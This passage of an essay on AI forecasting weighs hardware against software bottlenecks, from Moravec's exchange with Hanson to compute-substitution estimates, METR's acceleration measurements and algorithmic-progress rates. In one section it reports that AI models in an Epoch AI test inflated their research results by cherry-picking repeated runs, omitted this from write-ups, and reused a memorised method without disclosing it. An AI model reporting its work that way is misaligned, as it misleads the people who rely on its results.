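where λ is the rate of discovery. If there is an even chance of success within 20 years, λ is about 0.035. There is then a 10% chance that the idea arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 66. The second of these dates is about 22 times as far away as the first, whatever the value of λ.

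If human-level AI depends on a missing idea, it could arrive at any of a wide range of dates, including early ones. McCarthy concluded roughly this when he said that nobody could predict the date. Deutsch allowed that only a single idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. In a 2015 talk, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come.

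A critic who predicts a late date needs a further reason, such as a long list of missing ideas that researchers have to find one after another. If each idea takes ten years on average, five take an average of 50 years. Relative to the average wait, the uncertainty falls from 100% for one idea to 1/√5, or about 45%, for five. But the critic then has to explain why there are five. More researchers would bring the date forward. If the rate of discovery in the 20-year example doubled every five years, the chance of success would reach 50% in under ten years.

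Forecasts of technical progress have been both too early and too late. In 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021 and did not deliver it. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. If Byrnes's theory is right, there would be the least time to correct a forecast that was too late, because the systems that matter would look unimpressive until shortly before they surpassed people.

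## Does cheaper computing speed up the discovery of AI software?

Even if AI requires a new idea, faster computers could help researchers find it sooner. Researchers find ideas partly by trying things out, and cheaper computing lets them try more. This is the hardware forecasters' best reply to the software objection. They can accept that AI's arrival depends on when people find the right programs, and still argue that hardware affects how soon that happens.

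### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on computers that stayed at about 1 MIPS, and he credited its successes in the 1990s to faster ones. In the 1960s, an AI laboratory could buy a good fraction of 1 MIPS for a few million dollars. The price of 1 MIPS fell to $100,000 with the Vax in the early 1980s, about $10,000 with the Sun-3 workstation a few years later, and $1,000 with personal computers by 1990. Moravec argued that falling prices had put more machines in the hands of more AI researchers without making each machine faster. Once machines were this cheap, there was little left to save, and the typical speed rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

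Some of the new results clearly depended on faster computers. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken 250 weeks, or nearly five years.

Chess is a useful comparison because the freeze didn't affect chess programmers. Computer makers lent them their largest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, which programmers had selected by trial and error, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. Chess programmers worked in the same decades as everyone else in AI, which makes this better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But looking further ahead improves chess play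 unusually directly, and faster computers may help less with other problems.

People also kept having ideas despite the slow machines. Speech researchers adopted their main statistical method in the 1970s, and backpropagation became popular among neural network researchers in 1986, both during Moravec's thirty years. But researchers lacked a way to find out how well such ideas worked on problems of a realistic size.

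### Moravec's exchange with Hanson

In March 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that the power of the best machine had also stayed flat until 1990, but his figures covered mostly ordinary machines.

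Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford serious supercomputers, and that the special machines some laboratories got were disappointing. During a sabbatical in 1992, he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

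Moravec accepted that confiscating the computers of 99% of AI sites for the benefit of the other 1% would have put that 1% about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would then have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the confiscation would still have been worth doing. A tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the people would give each person ten times as much.

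Moravec's examples of progress came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need too much processing, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec agreed that intelligence required terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the work of acquiring it, and Moravec never answered directly. He said only that processing power set the pace of progress "under current circumstances", and that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers an enormous machine overnight.

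Language models have since supplied an answer. Vulcan's Project Halo paid about $10,000 for experts to encode each page of a chemistry textbook. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so for a page of 670 tokens and a network with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the work comes to

6 × 405 billion × 670 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

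One AI chip from 2024 can train a large language model on a page of text in about four seconds, for less than a cent. A 1-MIPS computer would need about 50 years. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because one page would teach it almost nothing without the trillions of other words it trains on. Still, fields that seemed to lack knowledge turned out to lack processing power too, at least where people had already written the knowledge down.

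### Four ways to spend $200 million

Moravec then made a small model of his own intuition. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer, which runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. The price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times the baseline, or about 20 doublings. With 1,000 researchers and a baseline computer for each, the field spends $200 million a year and reaches human-level AI in year 20.

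In the other three scenarios, Moravec fired researchers and gave the survivors bigger machines. He shared out the computers of the people who left but forgot to spend their salaries. With *N* researchers, the full budget gives each of them

($200 million − $100,000 × *N*) / ($100,000 × *N*) = 2,000/*N* − 1

baseline computers. The table compares this with Moravec's figures and adds the total working time before his date.

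| Researchers | Computing for each, according to Moravec | Computing the budget really buys | Moravec's date | Corrected date | Person-years of research before Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Year 20 | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | Year 19 | Year 18.4 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 15 | Year 17 | Year 16.1 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 199 | Year 14 | Year 12.4 | 140 |

The slip hardly matters because it never reaches a factor of two, which is one year's progress in hardware. The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that ten people would have to make in 140 person-years the discoveries that the full field makes in 20,000. Moravec wrote that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he didn't believe ten people could do it.

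Under these budgets, firing researchers also mostly redistributes computing power. The whole field owns the equivalent of 1,000 baseline machines in the first scenario and 1,990 in the last. Concentrating that power among ten researchers helps if AI needs one very large program. But if AI needs many small experiments, the ten can run only about twice as many as the whole field could before, with a hundredth of the people to design and interpret them.

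Hanson called this the start of a model. Moravec had assumed that the discoveries would be ready whenever the hardware was, which his critics doubted. To complete the model, Hanson wanted to know how many trials AI needs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on the speed of the machines and the number of researchers. Economists call such a rule a production function, and a planner could use one to work out the best times to hire people and buy computers.

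Without a production function, which relates research effort to discoveries, a forecast can make absurd plans look sensible. Hanson noted that if extra researchers never get in one another's way, the field should stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough. A million researchers could put in 20,000 person-years in about a week. The plan fails because discoveries build on earlier ones, a dependence that Moravec's model left out.

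### How speed turns into software

Faster computers can help to produce software in several different ways, and the evidence for each is different.

The simplest way cheaper computing speeds up discovery is by letting experiments finish sooner. A test that takes a year at 1 MIPS takes under 18 hours at 500 MIPS, so a researcher can look at the result the next day and try something else. The benefit shrinks once researchers have more results than they can interpret, or run out of ideas worth testing.

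Computers can also search for an answer that nobody has. EQP found a proof this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a recent case, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the ones that work. It found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. A search like this needs a quick way to score each candidate.

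Learning from examples can replace work that programmers would otherwise do by hand. Moravec described Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University that ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It detected words using statistical tables, which an automatic learning process set from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. He thought that programs using about 100 MIPS had too many adjustable settings for "overburdened programmers" to choose well.

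Finally, faster machines can make an old idea work after it had seemed to fail. Researchers then only have to discover that it now works. This mechanism fits the original forecasts best, because the software already exists and the timing depends on the hardware.

### Speech recognition stalls and recovers

Speech recognition seemed at first to follow Moravec's pattern, then for a time seemed to contradict it. In *Rest in Peas*, Robert Fortner (2010) argued that its accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80% of words in ordinary conversation. People get up to 98%, so the programs made ten times as many mistakes. Chips had kept improving, and in 2006 Google published a trillion-word collection of text, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that year that accuracy had not changed. Fortner noted that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and concluded that faster computers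 and more text could improve them no further.

Fortner's explanation was that recognisers of that period picked the most likely words without using their meaning, so they could easily confuse "recognize speech" with "wreck a nice beach". Some leading researchers had begun to propose studying how the brain processes language. He concluded that speech recognition needed AI first, although people had once expected it to lead to AI.

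The economics blog EconLog (2010) cited Fortner's essay as evidence against Kurzweil, arguing that raw computer power "is not enough to solve complex problems". A reader, Mark Bahner, found that the test series Fortner chose for his graph ended in 2002, so a flat line from 2001 meant very little. Another series in the same source showed improvement until 2004. Other readers noted that dictation programs worked well once they had adapted to one person's voice. The plateau was therefore real for telephone conversations between strangers, but Fortner had little evidence for how flat it was.

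It ended about fifteen months after his essay. In August 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported results on recorded telephone calls. They kept most of the standard recogniser but used a deep neural network for the part that judges which sound a slice of audio contains. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. This matched the best older system, which combined several recognisers and had trained on almost seven times as much speech. By 2016, another Microsoft team had cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone conversation to about 6%, level with the professional transcribers it tested.

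Fortner was right that better chips were not fixing the old method, and people did have to change it. The change also involved more than size. In Seide and colleagues' tests on a second set of calls, a network with seven layers got 17.1% of the words wrong, compared with 22.1% for a network with one extremely wide layer.

But the replacement was an old idea, and it didn't require anyone to find out how the brain understands language. Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others had combined small neural networks with the standard recogniser around 1990. Training deep networks on hundreds of hours of speech became practical when researchers began using graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. When Fortner wrote, a group at the University of Toronto had already got good results from deep networks on a small speech test.

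The case therefore supports a more complicated claim than either side made. Extra computing power improves a given method less and less, so a critic who watches only that method will see a plateau. But cheaper computing also changes which other methods are worth trying. Anyone who extrapolated from the accuracy of the old recognisers would have missed this, as would anyone who expected faster chips to improve those recognisers automatically.

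### A production function for AI research

Economists have now begun to estimate what Hanson asked for. In Whitfill and Wu's model, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems put in. Algorithms improve at the rate

θ × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>.

Here θ sets the overall speed, φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. *F* combines the two inputs:

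*F* = (γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

The weight γ gives the importance of compute. Most of the argument is about σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. A laboratory then gets far more research labour, perhaps from AI, but no more compute. The table shows the resulting research effort, *F*.

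| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

When σ is below 1, the laboratory soon has more ideas than it can test, so hiring more researchers achieves almost nothing. Clever researchers can make up for a shortage of compute when σ is above 1, by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones.

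The same formula shows what is wrong with Moravec's ten researchers. They have 1.99 times the field's original compute and a hundredth of its labour. With equal weights, their combined effort is 14% of the original if σ is 1, and 57% even if σ is 2. (Equal weights favour an even split of the budget, and the formula ignores any advantage of having the compute in one machine, so these figures are only a guide.)

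σ also affects whether AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, this happens when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off runaway progress without AI.

They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute compute for employees will buy much more compute per employee. If the relative price falls tenfold, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 10<sup>σ</sup>, which is about 3 if σ is 0.5 and 100 if σ is 2. Their data had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

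The simple model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the company's largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment gets more expensive, even though every operation gets cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

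Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year, because OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. A fixed ratio also fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, so the lower estimate is based on little real variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

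### How much compute did past inventions use?

Another approach is to add up the compute researchers used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 methods used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced those methods.

The amounts of compute were often small. All the experiments in the 2017 paper on the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on one machine with eight graphics chips, roughly as much as it takes to train nanochat, Karpathy's $100 chatbot. Nine of the 36 methods needed hardly any calculation to test, because they were faster ways of getting the same numerical results. Someone with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, could have developed about half of the 36 methods.

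"Small" is relative to recent hardware, though. At 1 MIPS, the transformer experiments would have taken more than a million years. Barnett's figures therefore support Moravec's view of the decades before 1990, but they cast doubt on the idea that researchers today need the very largest computers to make discoveries.

The compute used in these experiments also grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on the experiments must have nearly doubled annually. The experiments may have grown because the remaining ideas take larger experiments to find, which would be a version of the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured elsewhere. Researchers may instead have used more compute because they had it, and Barnett's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

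He also counted only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed a method still worked in a much larger model. If a company tries twenty ideas to find one good one, it could use many times more compute than the paper reports. But people with less compute would have been more careful with it, so the totals aren't the minimum needed either.

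Models of AI research still differ widely in their assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour costs make up about 70% of American research spending, and sets σ at 1. Ten times as much thinking would then produce 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5, times as much effort, with no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Progress can make AI cheaper to run on tasks it already does, or reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. These two kinds of progress have very different effects under these assumptions, because cheaper AI labour does little for the tasks that still need people. The paper mentions compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of the model.

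### Can AI make the discoveries?

Cheaper computing matters more if AI systems can do the research, because computing power then supplies labour as well as experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether they can. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a method that would improve on a strong existing one by as much as SDPO did. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

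In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but Sol's method slowed training and seemed to copy techniques the model already had access to.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Random variation alone makes this look like progress. If a useless method gives normally distributed scores, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both models had noted that this would inflate their results, but Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

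The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the method from memory, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a research project as well as finding the idea. But Epoch AI tested only one invention, so the result is weak evidence of how models would do on easier or more familiar ones. The Decoder reports that Sol trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, through the later stages of its development from a rather vague instruction, which is a large engineering job but doesn't require a new method.

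AI can speed up research without completing whole projects alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 measuring this effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it.

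The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear right answers. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

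If METR's main estimate is right, it excludes some values of σ. If the rate rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.72 times. If the index rises in proportion to research effort, and labour and compute have equal weights, even unlimited labour could not raise effort that far with a σ of 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Under the same assumptions, it would take about six times as much research labour as before with a σ of 0.5, and about three times with a σ of 1. Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that to double overall progress, AI has to speed up the research work itself by much more than double.

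Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks a twofold acceleration rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the more plausible view that they appear later. With a σ of 0.5, for example, a laboratory that has reached a 1.72-fold acceleration can never get past twofold without more compute. The value of some algorithms may also be apparent only in larger models than anyone can yet train, and extra researchers could not discover those algorithms any sooner.

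METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found rapid improvement in publicly available models. It measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On mostly software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because inventing a training method usually takes people much longer than 27 hours and is harder to check.

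Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

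By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two accounts may not conflict. The article uses the term for any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging new models. A laboratory can rely heavily on such help while its measured rate of progress stays the same, for instance if further improvements are also getting harder to find.

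## How far did AI software lag behind hardware, and how fast has it improved?

If software were the bottleneck, capable AI should have arrived well after computers became fast enough to run it. We can check this using Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 million MIPS or about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The lag is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which computer and which brain estimate we choose.

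### When computers passed Moravec's figure

TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Its *June 2005* list (2005) puts BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, first at 136.8 trillion floating-point operations per second. Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005) gives its earlier speed as 70.72 trillion. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) says that in November it was still the only system ever to exceed 100 trillion, so the largest computer passed Moravec's figure in the first half of 2005. By November BlueGene/L had reached 280.6 trillion, and eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* called it nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which fits Moravec's estimate.

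Moravec counted instructions, though, and the ranking counts floating-point operations. An instruction tells a processor to take one step, such as comparing two numbers or fetching one from memory. A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two numbers that can have fractional parts. The ratio between the two counts depends on the processor. An early processor could need dozens of instructions for one floating-point multiplication, while a single instruction on a modern AI chip can start hundreds of these multiplications.

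BlueGene/L shows how much this matters. TOP500 lists 65,536 processors running at 700 million cycles a second. Each could do four floating-point operations per cycle but start only two instructions, so the most it could manage was

65,536 × 700 million × 2 ≈ 92 trillion instructions per second, or 92 million MIPS.

That is just short of Moravec's figure, which the machine passed when IBM doubled its size later that year. Here the choice of unit changes the date by a few months.

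The type of arithmetic matters more for a cheap machine. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* puts the DGX-A100, a server that cost about $200,000 in 2020, at twice the speed of the Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2002. That is about 72 trillion operations per second. These speeds are for 64-bit numbers, but neural networks work well with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for video games with a starting price of $999, passed 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2018, but only when multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. The first gaming card to reach that speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was the RTX 5090 in January 2025. It cost $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, though the buyer still needed the rest of a computer. Moravec had expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s, so his hardware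 forecast was about right.

### How long was the lag?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a reasonable choice for the first broadly capable model because it did well on exams in many subjects without special training for them. Choosing GPT-3, from 2020, would shorten every lag by almost three years. The table compares GPT-4's release date with the year when the largest computer passed each of four estimates of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's figure comes from his estimate, reported by AI Impacts, that all living human minds together perform about 10<sup>26</sup> computations per second.

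| Brain estimate, in operations per second | First computer to pass it | Time until GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1980s) | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 21 years |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, 1998) | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 18 years |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil, 2005) | K computer, 2011 | 11 years |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom's upper figure, 1998) | Summit, 2018 | 5 years |

The lag is short or negative when measured from cheap machines. GPT-4 came four and a half years after the 2018 graphics card and almost two years before the 2025 one. But GPT-4 did not match people at everything. If no system does so yet, the lag since BlueGene/L has passed 21 years and is still growing.

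A lag of 18 years looks like good evidence for a software bottleneck, but part of it has another explanation. Brain estimates measure the compute that a finished mind uses, and leave out what it takes to train one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. BlueGene/L could in principle have run it at nearly 400 tokens a second. But training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would have kept BlueGene/L busy for

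3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> / (1.37 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or more than 70 years.

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have taken the same machine about 4,600 years. Even with a complete description of GPT-4's methods, the laboratory could not have used them in 2005. GPT-4 hardly lagged behind the hardware that its methods needed. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, a few months after a supercomputer first exceeded 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in the official ranking.

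McCarthy could have answered that those methods were wasteful and that better ones would have needed a far smaller computer. How much smaller depends on how fast the methods improve.

### Kurzweil's favourite example

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, took 44 times less training compute than it had in 2012. This measure puts software and hardware on the same scale, because a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance is worth as much at that level as a computer twice as fast.

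When Kurzweil replied to Allen, he cited a figure from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. It concerns linear programming, a way to find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory with a given number of machines. Grötschel said that one production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003:

82 years ≈ 43 million minutes ≈ 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms).

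Over those 15 years, hardware doubled in speed every 18 months and the algorithms about every 12.

The 82-year figure is an estimate. Gurobi (2015), which sells optimisation software, describes what seems to be the same test, on a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The testers ran the 1988 program on a computer from the early 2000s, where, by Grötschel's figures, it would have needed about 30 days. Running the old and new programs on the same machine is a sound way to separate software gains from hardware gains.

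Critics object that Kurzweil's example, linear programming, was the most favourable case available. Defenders answered that linear programming is important in almost every industry, which is true but doesn't make its progress typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied more than 100 families of algorithms. Many had stagnated, but for problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware.

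Progress in linear programming also slowed. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared programs from about 2001 with those of 2020. Over that period, hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became nine times faster for linear programming, or about 12% a year, and 50 times faster for a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. These averages understate the progress because they leave out many problems that the old programs could not solve.

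In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) sought a more representative picture by examining logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring of large numbers, whole-number optimisation and some kinds of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps. If those percentages compare numbers of doublings, algorithms improved between 32-fold and 1,000-fold while hardware improved 1,000-fold. The data were noisy and ended before deep learning took over, but they were already evidence against the idea that software barely improves.

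### Measuring progress in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to the systems that matter most here. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a published or newly measured score for predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles or in an older standard collection of text. Very few of these models had exactly the same score, so the researchers could not simply compare pairs. They fitted a formula instead:

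error = *A* / (*N*e<sup>*aY*</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / (*D*e<sup>*bY*</sup>)<sup>β</sup>.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *Y* is the year, counted from a fixed starting point. The constants *A*, *B*, α and β describe how the error falls as the network and its data grow. The constants *a* and *b* represent better methods, which lower the error as if the network and the text grew a little larger each year. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (*a* + *b*) years.

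In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the final version, they revised this to 6.1 months, while combining many versions of the formula gave 7.5 months. A halving time of 7.5 months means that a given result needs about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. By comparison, Kurzweil thought that programmers' productivity doubled every six years.

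The 95% interval around the combined estimate runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, which means the compute needed could be falling by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to about 130 each year. The researchers doubt the fast end. They had little data from before 2017, and models grew while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also counts gains from better training text as algorithmic progress, and it leaves out everything developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length.

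### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one measure of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and network size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) surveys such estimates and adds a best guess for all training, including the later stages.

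| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, combined estimate | 3-fold | 1.4 to 130 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

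Some of the disagreement is noise, because a trend line fitted to a handful of models can imply absurdly fast progress. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million times, in a year. Another problem is that the formula Ho and colleagues used treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make their estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

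The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the usual count ignores the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. Even estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of between six and eight months, but one concerns training compute up to 2023, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices companies charge for running finished models.

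Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress. Developers filter their text more carefully, generate new text with other models and spend billions of dollars on practice tasks. If so, the term "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer. This matters for the software objection because a company can buy data, unlike the ideas McCarthy thought were missing.

A simple comparison still supports the view that progress has been fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this required software to improve two- to fivefold a year.

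The answer for BlueGene/L depends on which rate in this range is correct. Training GPT-4 on it with 2022 methods would have taken about 4,600 years. Four more years of progress would reduce that to 700 years at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, 57 years at threefold, and less than six months at tenfold. McCarthy's belief that old computers were fast enough looks much more plausible at the tenfold rate than at 1.6-fold. But the calculation assumes that the savings do not depend on learning from larger models or on text that did not exist in 2005.

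The rate also bears on whether progress could continue if people stopped adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.51-fold a year, and sets this against growth in research staff of about 2.36-fold a year:

ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort has produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 doublings, so the true figure could be above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI researchers that become cheaper to run could in principle sustain their own improvement, provided they can also take over enough kinds of work, but if it is below 1, such progress would fade. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains affects the results more than all the other inputs combined.

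### Dividing the credit between methods and scale

Ho and colleagues also estimated that 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models came from larger networks and more data, and 5% to 40% from better methods. Better methods contributed 44% of the gain between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 in 2019.

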